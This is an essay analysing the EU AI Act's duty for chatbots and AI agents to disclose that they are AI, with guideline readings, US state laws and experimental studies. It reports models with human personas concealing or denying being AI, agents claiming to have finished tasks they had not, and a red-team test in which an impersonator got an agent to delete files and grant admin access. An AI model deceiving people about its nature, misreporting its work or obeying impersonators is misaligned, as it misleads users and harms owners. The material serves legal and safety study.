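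*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute experiment. Jones worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. Participants had chosen correctly in 54.6% of these pairs. They were right 68.5% of the time when the AI had no persona, but only 39.9% when it had one. Longer conversations were not consistently easier to judge, so more time to talk may not help much. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, chose correctly in 89% of the pairs, but the test in Article 50(1) is what is obvious to a person.

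Other experiments have had less alarming results. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a small study of group chats between people and AI systems, participants could tell which was which with relatively high accuracy, though they still took some of the AI systems for humans.

Voice assistants have been easier to recognise. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded conversations between 28 people and nine systems that listen and answer in speech. They asked 397 people to judge whether the speakers in short recordings were human. Listeners thought the AI was human in 7% to 31% of cases, depending on the system. They thought human speakers were human in 87% of cases in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems made sense but had a rigid rhythm, and they rarely hesitated or said "um".

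These results also need caution because the researchers collected the judgements up to September 2025, and newer voices may be more convincing. Listeners heard recordings of other people's conversations and could not ask questions themselves. If up to 31% of judgements mistake a machine for a human, the voice alone does not leave "almost no doubt" that one is talking to an AI.

The experiments support the Commission's claim, but only for AI that people must recognise from the conversation itself. Jones and Bergen removed the clues that a product's name, advertising or design would normally give. Their results are a good reason to require notices at help desks, on social networks and in online games. They provide little evidence about people who choose to open an app they know is an AI chatbot.

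### Does knowing about chatbots help?

The Commission's distinction between knowing about AI and recognising it has some experimental support. Jones and Bergen asked participants how much they knew about large language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither answer consistently predicted how well they identified the human. Some participants' ideas about modern chatbots misled them into choosing ELIZA as the human, because it was sarcastic or rude and they did not expect that of an AI.

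In Li and colleagues' study of speech, the listeners most familiar with AI judged 78.8% of the recordings correctly, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. But even the most familiar listeners were wrong about one time in five, so a provider cannot assume that its users will recognise a bot just because most of them have used ChatGPT.

The claim about vulnerable people is true of almost any system open to the public. How much worse they are at recognising AI is less clear. Li and colleagues found that younger listeners did better than older ones, while Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of age. Neither study was designed to measure how well children or people with cognitive disabilities recognise AI. The dispute is about the legal consequences of having such people in the audience.

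### Do the Guidelines go further than the law?

In paragraph 45 of the Guidelines, the European Commission says that the exception "cannot be relied upon" if the public or consumers who can use a system include vulnerable people to whom it is less obvious that they are dealing with an AI. One can object that this replaces the Act's test of what is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person, since the Commission seems to ask whether anyone in the audience might be confused. Children and older people can use most consumer products, so the exception would then apply to almost no consumer products.

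Recital 132 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, supports this objection. After repeating the exception for obvious cases, the recital says that providers should consider the characteristics of vulnerable groups "when implementing that obligation". On its natural reading, this affects how a provider gives a notice that is already required, for example by using simpler words for children. The recital also refers to vulnerable groups with whom the system "is intended to interact", which is narrower than everyone who might access it.

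The Commission also says providers should interpret the exception consistently with consumer law. But under the case law that Hinrichs and De Hert describe, a practice is not unfair if it would distort only the behaviour of consumers who are less careful than average. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that removes the exception because of the least attentive users.

However, consumer law gives those users some protection. Under Article 5 of the EU's 2005 unfair practices directive, a court judges a practice aimed at a particular group by its effect on that group's average member, so an advertisement aimed at children must not mislead the average child. The same test applies to a practice aimed at everyone if the trader could reasonably foresee that it would distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group of consumers who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age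 or credulity (*Article 5 Prohibition of unfair commercial practices*, in the legal database Better Regulation). Ondrejová (2025), a Czech legal scholar, describes the directive as protecting both average and particularly vulnerable consumers.

This is a good reply to the claim that the average-consumer standard ignores vulnerable people, but it does not fully justify paragraph 45. The directive covers vulnerable consumers in a separate provision, and the legislators did not include an equivalent in Article 50(1). Even under the directive, the presence of vulnerable people does not decide the case, because a court still has to ask how the average member of their group would react.

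The best way to reconcile the Guidelines with the Act is to ask the same question about AI. If a provider can foresee that many children will use its system, it should check whether the AI would be obvious to an average child of that age. If so, the exception can still apply. The Commission's examples fit this interpretation. It exempts AI in appliances, even though children and older people live in homes with talking ovens. It also exempts single-player game characters if the AI is obvious to all users, "including vulnerable persons". That condition would make no sense if the presence of vulnerable people alone ruled out the exception.

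Under this interpretation, the maker of a talking oven probably needs no notice. The provider of a famous chatbot would still struggle to show that an average young child or people with dementia would find it obvious that they are talking to an AI, especially if the chatbot has a natural voice. The Court of Justice has not yet settled the point, and a provider could argue that the Act does not require this extra step at all.

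### AI that investigates crime

Article 50(1) also exempts AI systems that the law authorises to "detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences", subject to safeguards for other people's rights. The European Commission gives the example of an undercover AI agent. Police might use one to pose as a teenager in a chat room where they suspect adults of grooming children. An AI notice would warn the suspects and defeat the operation.

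The authorisation must come from EU law or from national law that complies with it. That law must specify for what purposes and in what circumstances the authorities may use such systems. The European Commission's May draft also required the law to specify the AI system itself. The Commission dropped this requirement from the final text, so a general power to conduct online investigations can be enough if it covers the use of AI and contains suitable safeguards.

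The final text is narrower about who may use the exception. The draft mentioned private companies such as banks and security firms, provided that the law authorised their use of AI against crime. The Commission now mentions only public authorities, which need not be police forces. Article 50(1) itself does not specify who must operate the system, so a bank with legal authorisation could still argue that the exception covers it.

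The exception depends on how the authorities use the system. If a police force uses the same software for undercover work and for answering questions about lost property, people asking about lost property must still be told that they are dealing with an AI. Because the duty falls on the provider, the software's maker would need to build in a notice that the police can switch off only for authorised operations. The exception also doesn't change the rules on criminal evidence, so the police may have to disclose to a defendant that an undercover "teenager" was an AI.

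The exemption does not cover systems through which the public can report crimes. A chatbot on a police website that takes reports of stolen bicycles therefore needs an AI notice, even if it sorts the reports for investigators. The Commission says the same of fraud hotlines run by banks or public authorities and of virtual assistants that take statements from witnesses. It added police telephone lines for general enquiries in the final text.

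The Commission does not explain this limit, but reporting a crime clearly differs from undercover work. Someone reporting a burglary is not a suspect, and the police gain nothing by hiding the AI from them. The caller may need to know whether an officer has heard the report or a machine has only placed it in a queue. The police also could not easily rely on the obviousness exception, since anyone may need to report a crime and many callers will expect an officer to answer.

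## What the notice must say, where and when

A provider that cannot rely on either exception must decide how to word its AI notice, and where and when to give it. The Act prescribes no wording beyond the general standard in Article 50(5). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, people must receive the information in a "clear and distinguishable manner", no later than their first contact with the system, and in a form that meets any accessibility rules that already apply.

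### Clear, distinguishable and on time

According to the European Commission, information is clear if the people concerned, including people with disabilities, will notice it, understand it easily and be able to access it. It is distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from other information and from its surroundings. A notice in tiny grey letters under a chat window may be distinguishable, but few visitors will notice it. If a welcome message mentions AI between the opening hours and the cookie policy, visitors will see the message but may miss the mention of AI.

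The Commission also rules out information that people can easily overlook in normal use, for example because it is in a manual or under several layers of menus. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, noted that two well-known chatbots used small type for their AI labels in January 2026.

The deadline applies to each person separately. If a robot in a hotel lobby tells one guest that it is an AI, it must tell the next guest too. The notice comes too late if a bot asks for a customer's name and complaint before it says it is an AI.

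The Commission is less clear about whether returning users need another notice. In one passage, it expects one prominent notice before a person's first interaction with a system to be enough in most cases. In another, it asks for a notice at least once at the start of a session, but does not define "session". If a customer asks her bank's chatbot about a fee in the morning and a lost card in the afternoon, she would need one notice under the first passage and probably two under the second. The chatbot's provider can avoid having to choose between these readings by keeping a label visible whenever the chat window is open.

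### Accessibility

Article 50 adds no accessibility rules. The European Commission tells providers to check whether existing law covers their product, and names two directives. One applies to the websites and mobile apps of public bodies, so it covers a city council's chatbot. The other applies to certain products and services, including online shops and consumer banking.

These rules affect both the wording of the notice and how a developer builds it. Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. It cannot read the words "AI assistant" in a picture unless the developer adds a text description. If a talking avatar on a website gives the notice aloud, deaf visitors need it in writing.

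A company that neither directive covers still has to consider disabled users. The Commission treats accessibility as part of a notice's clarity and expects providers to adapt the notice if people with disabilities are reasonably likely to use the system.

### Forms that work and forms that fail

The notice must explicitly tell people that they are dealing with something artificial and non-human. The European Commission suggests "You are interacting with an AI system" for text and "This is an AI-powered assistant" for speech. In a chat, the sentence can go in a banner or in the bot's first message. The Commission recommends placing any accompanying notice near the box where people type. A permanent label or icon can reinforce the sentence, and an icon is easier to recognise if the provider uses the same one across all its services.

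The Commission also lists forms of notice that are not enough by themselves. It explains why for some, and the reasons for the rest follow from its definitions of "clear" and "distinguishable".

| Used alone | Why it fails | What would work |
|---|---|---|
| A clause in the terms and conditions | Few people read it before they start chatting | The same statement in the chat itself |
| An invisible watermark | Only software can detect it | A sentence that people can see or hear |
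| "Your assistant" | A human employee can also be an assistant | "Your AI assistant" |
| "Services on this website use AI" | Visitors cannot tell whether this means the chat, the search box or the product suggestions | "You are chatting with an AI", in the chat window |
| "This system uses LLMs" | Many people do not know the abbreviation for large language models, and the sentence does not tell them who is answering | "An AI is answering your questions" |
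| A tone at the start of a call | Callers do not know what the tone means | A spoken sentence, with or without the tone |

The Commission accepts a chatbot that opens by saying it is based on AI technology, but rejects "this system uses LLMs". Both describe the technology, but most people will understand from the first statement that a machine is answering them.

The common line "AI can make mistakes" is a borderline case that the Commission does not discuss. It mentions AI only to warn about accuracy, so a customer chatting with a help desk could think that an employee is typing the answers and using AI to look things up. A provider would be safer adding "You are chatting with an AI" before the warning.

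### A web chat

Suppose an electricity company's chat window shows a photograph of a young woman in a headset and the name "Sophie, your assistant". The first message is "Hi, I'm Sophie! What can I do for you today?" A line in small type at the bottom of the website reads "Services on this website use AI", and clause 14 of the terms of use explains that the chat is automated.

This version fails because neither of the company's two AI disclosures appears where the conversation takes place, and the photograph and the word "assistant" both suggest a human.

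In a corrected version, the company changes the name to "Sophie, AI assistant" and replaces the photograph with a simple drawing of a robot. The first message reads, "Hi, I'm Sophie. I'm an AI, not a person. I can help with bills, meter readings and power cuts." The words "You are chatting with an AI" stay beside the input box after the first message scrolls out of view. The company can keep the name Sophie because the Commission objects to human-like features that may mislead people, and the rest of the window now makes clear that Sophie is an AI.

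### A phone line

An insurer's voice bot answers with a two-note chime and then says in a natural voice, "Good morning, this is Tom from the claims team. We may record this call and use AI to improve our service. How can I help?" Callers will probably conclude that Tom is an employee and that AI analyses the recordings afterwards. Mentioning AI in this way makes the call more misleading, because it suggests that AI is used for something other than the conversation itself.

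The corrected greeting is "Good morning. You are speaking to an AI assistant, not a person. We may record this call. What has happened?" The caller now learns about the AI before answering any question.

Some callers start talking before the greeting ends, and a bot that stops whenever it hears a voice may never finish the notice. If the caller interrupts the greeting, the insurer's bot could begin its next reply with "I'm the AI assistant", in line with the reminders the Commission suggests for voice systems. It should do the same when an employee hands the caller back to it.

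### Notices for children

If a system may interact with children, the European Commission requires a notice that suits their age and that they can easily understand and find. This also applies to public products aimed at adults, so an electricity company's chatbot needs simple wording even if few children use it.

The Commission wants notices to meet more criteria when a system's target audience includes children. These notices should be as short and simple as possible, appear at the moment they become relevant and be in an official language of the country where the company offers the service. They should also engage children, for example through pictures, videos or characters, and give them the information gradually so that they remember it.

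A homework helper for ten-year-olds might start with "I'm a computer program. I'm not a real person, and I can get things wrong." If a child later thanks it for being a good friend, it could repeat that it is a computer program. A cartoon robot could speak these lines, but a lifelike animated child would be a poor choice because its appearance would contradict them.

### When one notice is enough

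The European Commission expects a single prominent notice to be enough in most cases, but says reminders are "likely to be necessary" in riskier ones. It names several situations:

- The system interacts with children, older people, people with disabilities or people with low literacy.
- A conversation is long and sensitive or immersive, for example because the user is in emotional distress or at risk of addiction-like behaviour.
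- People are more likely to be misled, as with financial, legal or health advice, insurance and complaints.
- Users may become emotionally attached to the system, as with AI companions.
- People need to stay aware of what an AI agent is doing and keep control of it.

The better reading of this list is that the provider should consider what is happening in the conversation as well as who might be using the system. On that reading, someone who asks a pharmacy's bot when the shop closes needs no reminder, whatever their age. Read literally, the list would cover most public chatbots, because older people use almost all of them and many support bots handle complaints. The general rule that one notice is enough would then apply to little more than tools for professionals. The Commission also wants notices to be proportionate, and warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring messages that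 appear too often.

The Commission sets no interval for reminders and mentions "context-aware disclosures", so a provider can tie reminders to events in the conversation. A bank's chatbot could give one notice when a customer asks to block a card, and a second if she then asks whether to move her savings into shares. A companion app could remind a user that it is an AI after he writes that nobody else understands him.

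### Reminder intervals in the United States

Several US states require chatbots to repeat the notice at fixed intervals, but only companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship. *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the legal definitions of such chatbots are often broad, and that people also use general services such as ChatGPT as companions.

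New York's rule has applied since November 2025. *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires a companion's operator to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human. The operator need not do this more than once a day, but must repeat the notice at least every three hours in a continuing interaction. The daily limit settles the question about returning users that the European Commission left open.

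California's basic duty is narrower than the EU's, which requires the provider to give notice unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI. In California, an operator must give notice if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into believing it was human, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. California's original 2025 law, SB 243, always requires disclosure to users the operator knows are minors. It also requires the operator to remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, according to the text in ETO's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*.

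California amended the section containing this reminder on 10 September 2026, through the act reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The act also limits how long minors may talk to chatbots, as Lecher reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). If a minor's limit is shorter than three hours, the session will end before a three-hour reminder is due.

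Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), all users must receive a notice at the start and every three hours, or every hour if the operator knows that the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors. *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that businesses that comply with California's law may not comply with Washington's or Oregon's.

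| Law | Notice at the start | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the European Commission interprets it | All users, unless the AI is obvious | No fixed interval, but likely to be necessary in riskier situations |
| New York | All users of companions, at most once a day | At least every three hours for all users |
| California, SB 243 as enacted in 2025 | Users whom the chatbot would otherwise mislead, and all known minors | At least every three hours for known minors |
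| Washington, from January 2027 | All users of companion chatbots | Every three hours, or every hour for minors |

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argued for repeated notices when the state adopted its rule. He said that people who know they are talking to an AI still begin to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment, according to BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). Researchers have begun to test whether reminders have this effect.

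A fixed interval is easy to program and easy for a supervisor to check, but it does not depend on what the user is saying. A teenager in New York who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every evening gets a notice at the start of each conversation and no reminder. The EU approach could require a reminder after ten minutes if the teenager seems distressed, but a provider cannot be sure in advance that it has chosen the right moments. A company that serves both markets cannot assume that a three-hour timer alone would satisfy a European supervisor, but it could use New York's three hours as a maximum interval and add reminders tied to events.

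New York has since gone beyond requiring notices to protect minors. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans companion chatbots from twelve kinds of "unsafe" behaviour towards users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). From 1 January 2027, a companion chatbot may not tell minors that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions. The bill text, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), sets civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and keeps the older three-hour rule.

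### When someone asks, or seems confused

The European Commission says that providers must also design their systems to disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks about the system's nature or the origin of the interaction, or when the conversation gives reason to think that the person is likely to be misled or confused about this. A caller who asks "Am I talking to a real person?" must get a truthful answer, even if the bot has already given proper notice.

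Confusion about whether a chatbot is human is harder to recognise than a direct question. If a customer tells an electricity company's bot that it has a lovely voice and asks which town it works in, the bot should say it is an AI, even though he has not asked. The Commission does not explain how certain the provider must be that a user is confused. Many people thank chatbots or wish them a nice weekend out of habit, and a notice after every courtesy would soon irritate users.

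Article 50 does not mention questions or confusion, so a provider could argue that a clear notice at the start is enough. This argument is weak if the bot later claims to be human, because paragraph 1 requires a design that keeps people informed, and someone who believes the bot's claim is no longer informed. The argument is stronger if the bot only fails to detect that a user is confused.

Washington State has a similar duty in its statute. According to the state legislature's bill text, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent companion chatbots from claiming to be human, "including when asked". They must also prevent other output that conflicts with the notice. The "reasonable measures" standard allows for some failures, whereas the European Commission calls for disclosure in "all situations".

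Disclosure is difficult in role-play because users of companion apps often want a character who stays in role. Gausen and colleagues propose separating questions about identity from questions about role. Under their proposal, a system should always answer "Are you a human?" truthfully, but it may say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" because an AI can play that role. They would also let a character say yes to "Are you a woman?"

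The European Commission's rule is stricter in that it also covers people who seem confused. If a lonely user asks "Are you my girlfriend?" and then suggests meeting at a café, the app should explain that it is an AI. The Commission makes no exception for users who asked for the role-play. The app need only answer them with one sentence outside the story, and can then return to the character.

### Do models with a human persona admit to being AI?

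Companies usually control a chatbot's behaviour with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the language model receives before the user's first message. If the prompt gives the model a human name and biography, the model may say it is human when someone asks what it is.

Gausen and colleagues tested this on six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. They asked each model 20 versions of a direct question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 system prompts, and repeated every combination ten times, for 7,000 answers per model. They counted only explicit statements that the system was an AI as disclosure, and treated jokes and evasive replies as failures.

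When the prompt described a helpful assistant, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. The exception was Hume's EVI, which did so much less often. A simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, reduced disclosure to under 50% in most models. An instruction to stay in character reduced it further. When the prompt told the models never to say they were AI, all six disclosed it in less than 1.5% of answers.

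The researchers also added a line to the prompt telling the model always to disclose that it was AI when asked. If the same prompt also told it to hide that it was AI, disclosure stayed below 25%. They also asked GPT-4o and EVI the questions aloud. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in writing, but EVI showed no consistent pattern, so a provider cannot assume that test results from text hold for speech, or the reverse.

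*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, found the same weakness in three commercial models. None ever disclosed that it was an AI when prompted to maintain a human persona.

Most companies that give a chatbot a persona only want it to sound competent, unlike a scammer, who wants it to lie. Diep, who works at Google, studied the companies' case in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), using sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download. Diep gave each model four professional personas in turn, plus two neutral settings for comparison, and asked it four questions about its knowledge and the limits of that knowledge, such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" Fifty conversations for each combination produced 19,200 answers.

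In the neutral settings, the models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers. With a professional persona, they did so in only 36.2%. The rate was 60.1% for a financial adviser persona and 24% for a neurosurgeon. Some models made up a medical degree and years of operations. Larger models were not consistently more truthful.

Diep then tested whether a small change to the neurosurgeon's prompt would help.

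| Change to the prompt | Answers that disclosed the AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" in place of "You are" | 12.4% |
| Added: "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Added: "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

The specific instruction worked far better than the general one, but a third of the answers still did not disclose the AI. Its effect also varied between models. One model's disclosure rate rose by 89.5 percentage points, while another's fell by 8.

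Gausen and colleagues asked the models directly what they were, whereas Diep never asked whether they were AI, so Diep's low figures do not mean that the models would have lied if asked. Diep's test is closer to the European Commission's case of a confused user, who believes the chatbot is a neurosurgeon and asks where it trained. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Gausen and colleagues tested only single questions in English, so their results may not hold for long conversations or other languages.

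### What a provider should do about it

A provider cannot safely rely on the model's answers to inform people that they are talking to an AI. Many users will never ask, and some who do may get a false answer. If 5,000 people a month ask a chatbot whether it is human and it answers truthfully 99% of the time, it misleads 50 of them. A written label or a recorded greeting does not depend on what the model says.

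The label does not fully replace truthful answers either. Gausen and colleagues point out that a company that installs the chatbot can leave out the label, and that a phone call has no screen to show it on. They recommend training the model itself to disclose that it is AI, so that the disclosure remains wherever a company uses the model. A provider that buys its model from another company may be unable to do this, but it can add a filter that recognises questions about the chatbot's identity and inserts a fixed answer. Providers can update a filter quickly, although users can sometimes get round it with unusual wording.

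Providers also need to test the chatbot with the instructions it will run on, because a model that answers truthfully as a neutral assistant may not do so as "Marta, 28, from our support team". This is difficult when each business customer writes its own system prompt. The provider could place its disclosure rule where customers cannot edit it, reject prompts that tell the bot to pose as a human, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model. Gausen and colleagues have published their test code, which a provider could adapt to its own prompts and languages. It would have to add examples of confused users, because a filter that looks only for "Are you human?" will miss the widower who asks which town the bot works in.

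## AI agents that contact other people

People who talk to a shop's chatbot have opened its chat window, and the provider controls what they see there. An AI agent, which carries out tasks for someone with limited supervision, may instead phone a restaurant or write to a landlord. The people it contacts did not choose to use AI and may not be able to tell that they are dealing with it, since an email from a tenant's address looks as if the tenant wrote it.

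The provider may not know in advance whom its agent will contact. If a user tells an agent to "organise my move", it might write to removal firms, an electricity company and the neighbours. The provider cannot put a permanent label in the neighbours' email programs.

Article 50(1) still places the whole duty on the provider. If the provider doesn't build the notice into the agent, that paragraph doesn't require anyone else to tell the landlord they are dealing with an AI.

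### What the Guidelines ask of agents

The chatbot rule covers an AI agent that can interact with the person instructing it, or with other people while it carries out a task, according to paragraph 31 of the European Commission's Guidelines. The Commission's examples of such tasks are booking, handling correspondence, negotiating contracts and making purchases.

Providers must design these agents to disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. The Commission says this is needed to make clear where a message comes from, who gave the agent authority to send it, and who is accountable for the consequences.

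Providers often cannot reliably tell before release whether an agent will deal directly with other people. The Commission says that they should then design the agent "at the architecture level", and instruct it, to disclose that it is AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, including someone acting for a company. An email to a firm's general enquiries address would therefore need a notice, because an employee may well open it, but an order that goes straight into a shop's ordering software probably would not.

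The Commission doesn't explain what "architecture level" means, but it must mean more than an instruction to the model, because the same sentence mentions instructions separately. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction about security. It recommends that developers restrict what the model's tools can do, because a model may ignore an instruction such as "do not delete files".

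For disclosure, this would mean that the agent's email tool adds "Sent by an AI agent for Elena Novak" to every message, whatever the model writes. Some users will ask their agent to write as if the user had written the message, and the models that Gausen and colleagues tested usually hid that they were AI when instructed to. A fixed line is harder to add when the agent works through an ordinary web browser. If the agent types into a landlord's contact form, the provider may have to rely on the model to include the notice.

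The agent should also identify itself as an AI to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result. Most users rarely need reminding that the agent they set up is an AI, but a reminder is more useful when the agent reports on its work, because agents can be wrong about what they have done. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the computer system showed they had not.

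The Commission's key steps include those where the agent relies on output from other AI systems. Taken literally, this only requires the agent to say again at that point that it is an AI. Users would benefit more from learning, for example, that the price they are about to accept came from another AI.

Providers can't avoid the notice by splitting an agent in two and relying on the exclusion for traffic between machines. If one agent plans an evening out and has another call the restaurant, the restaurant must still be told that an AI is calling.

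### A restaurant, a landlord and a removal firm

Suppose Elena uses a personal agent to book a table, complain to her landlord about a broken boiler and negotiate the price of a move. The removal firm has its own sales agent, made by another company, and an employee supervises it. Under the Guidelines, the notices would work as follows.

| Contact | Who must learn what | Who must build this in |
|---|---|---|
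| Elena's agent phones the restaurant | The employee who answers: the caller is an AI acting for Elena | The provider of Elena's agent |
| Elena's agent emails the landlord | The landlord: the email comes from an AI acting for Elena | The provider of Elena's agent |
| Elena's agent bargains with the sales agent | The firm's employee, if they are reasonably likely to deal with Elena's agent: it is an AI acting for Elena | The provider of Elena's agent |
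| The sales agent asks the employee to approve a discount | The employee: the request comes from an AI | The provider of the sales agent |
| Elena's agent asks her to accept the price | Elena: an AI is asking for her authorisation | The provider of Elena's agent |

When phoning a restaurant, the agent could begin, "Hello, I'm an AI assistant calling for Elena Novak. Do you have a table for four on Friday?" If the employee hands the phone to the manager, the agent should repeat the notice, because the manager has not heard it. If a voice bot answers, nobody needs the notice at first, but an employee could take over the call, so it is safer for the agent to give it anyway.

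The European Commission suggests putting an AI label at the top of the email. Elena could avoid the label by using the agent only to help draft the complaint, then sending it and dealing with the landlord's answer herself.

The harder case is an agent that shows Elena a draft and sends it when she taps "approve". Elena may have reviewed the email properly, but the exemption for reviewed messages also calls for a human to send them, and here the agent did. Her tap arguably counts as sending, just as a manager sends a letter that an assistant posts. That argument is unconvincing if the agent also reads and answers the landlord's reply, because the landlord is then corresponding mainly with the agent.

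In the negotiation, whether Elena's agent must disclose that it is an AI depends on what the removal firm's employee does. If the two agents settle the price and the employee only sees the total in a weekly report, the agents are dealing only with each other. If the employee reads an offer from Elena's agent and types a reply, a human is dealing directly with that agent and must know it is an AI. The provider of Elena's agent can't know which will happen, so the agent should say that it is an AI in its first message, in words a person can read.

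The Guidelines do not settle whether a notice is due when the employee reads the offers but never replies. The lack of a two-way exchange suggests that it is not. But the Commission excludes only messages that are not intended to reach a human, and a firm that has someone supervising the negotiation presumably intends that person to see some of the messages. A notice in the first message would again avoid the problem.

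### Must an agent name the person it acts for?

Article 50(1) does not mention the person an AI system acts for, so the European Commission appears to have added a duty through guidance that it admits is non-binding.

The advice that agents should disclose whom they represent was probably added after the May draft. The law firm Covington (2026) reported in its summary of that draft that agents should disclose that they are AI, but did not mention the person represented. In July, Mishcon de Reya's summary of the updated guidance on agents included disclosing that person.

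The requirement that an AI notice name the AI's client is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that an exposure notice under paragraph 3 need not explain what the system is for. Under that view, it is enough to say that a system is operating.

Naming the client can also do harm. A woman who plans to leave a violent partner may want an agent to ask about flats without revealing who is looking. A man may want to find out what a clinic charges for an embarrassing treatment without being named. Either could phone and ask without giving a name, and nothing in Article 50(1) suggests that they should lose this option by using an agent.

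The best argument for the requirement is that the rule is meant to prevent impersonation and deception. Someone who uses a bank's chatbot knows that the bank is behind it. A landlord who gets a message from "an AI assistant" knows that it comes from a machine, but not whether his tenant, a letting platform or a stranger is behind it, so he may still be badly mistaken about who is contacting him. He also cannot judge whether the agent has authority to end the tenancy, or whom to hold responsible if it makes a false promise.

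This shows why naming the client is useful, but the Act's text does not require it. An agent that says "I'm an AI calling for a private customer" has told the restaurant what Article 50(1) requires, and a provider would have a good chance of defending that sentence in court. The provider's position would be weaker if the agent's silence about its client misled people, for example if a landlord took it for the letting platform's own assistant.

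However, supervisors will start from the Guidelines, and naming the client usually has no drawback because the restaurant needs a name for the booking anyway. A sensible design would give the name by default and let the user withhold it for simple enquiries.

### Everyone an agent affects

In April 2026, before the Commission had issued any guidance on agents, Nannini and colleagues argued that the duty extends beyond the user to everyone "whose rights or interests are touched by the agent's actions". Their examples are a person who receives an agent's email, the audience of its social media posts, and someone whose account changes because the agent called another company's software.

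The Guidelines support them on the email, and also cover AI bots on social networks, at least where people can exchange messages with the bot. If Elena's agent instead changes an account, for example by cancelling a shared streaming subscription through the company's software, her flatmate loses access but has not interacted with the agent. Other laws may entitle him to an explanation, but Article 50(1) does not, because it protects only people who interact with an AI.

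Nannini and colleagues also suspect that developers largely lack the means to inform all these people. They cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products. Fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed formal safety policies, and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. These figures are discouraging, but they do not measure whether agents identify themselves in emails and calls.

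### False identities

Nannini and colleagues also object that an attacker can fake an agent's identity, leaving the people contacted unable to tell which system they are dealing with. They argue that this makes the transparency duty "structurally undeliverable".

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), researchers attacked working AI agents. In one test, a researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to that of an agent's owner. In the original channel, the agent detected the false identity by checking the account's user ID. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent accepted them as its owner. It then complied with requests to shut down its system, delete files and give the researcher administrator access.

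In that test, the attacker impersonated the agent's owner and the victim was the agent, so the result does not show that people mistook one agent for another. It does show that a display name proves little about identity, and people who receive messages from agents will often have no better evidence of who sent them.

"Undeliverable" is still too strong a word for the basic AI notice, because even a fraudster's agent can deliver it. Suppose such an agent writes to Elena's landlord, "I am an AI acting for Elena Novak. Please return her deposit to this new account." The landlord correctly learns that he is dealing with an AI. The notice is false about whom the agent acts for, and the Commission added that part. A name that nobody can check may even make the fraud more convincing.

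### Credentials that a recipient can check

The European Commission suggests that agents disclose their identity "to the extent feasible in a verifiable manner". It points to the EU Digital Identity Wallets, which let people store official proofs about themselves, and to European Business Wallets, which were still a proposal in July 2026. Both could hold electronic attestations, which are digital statements by an issuer that software can check for authenticity.

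For Elena's move, an attestation might state that, until the end of the month, her agent may hire a removal firm on her behalf for up to €800. The agent would present it at the start of the negotiation. Before accepting an offer, the removal firm's software would check that the attestation is genuine and that the price is within the limit.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on identity for autonomous agents, lists threats beyond forged names that such a system should counter. An attacker may present another agent's credentials, or run many agents that each have valid credentials. An owner may deny responsibility for what an agent did. An agent may overspend its budget or continue after its authority has expired. Limits on price and time, like those in Elena's attestation, help only if the other side checks them.

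Credentials are better suited to negotiations between agents than to most contact with people. A waiter on the phone cannot inspect a credential, and a landlord's email program may not display one. Since a machine-readable mark alone is not enough, the agent would still need to say in plain words that it is an AI. A careful recipient could then use the credential to check that claim.

### What OpenAI and Meta have announced

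Consumer agents of this kind are now on sale in the EU. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that work continuously with their own computer and browser. Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) reported that Business Premium customers in the European Economic Area could use them at first, but Pro subscribers could not. OpenAI extended them to its other paid plans there on 2 December, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Five days later, Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced that the company's own agent had arrived in the EU. Article 50 already applied when both products reached the EU, so the duty to give an AI notice covered them from the start.

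The companies' publicity focuses on the user. The headings of OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) cover secure sign-ins, rules for taking action and a separate check before a dot acts, but none concerns the people a dot contacts. Meta's summary of its announcement offers help with booking a ski weekend and finding handmade gifts, without mentioning any commitment to tell the hotel or craftsman that an AI is writing. The agents may still identify themselves in use, but neither company promises this in these statements.

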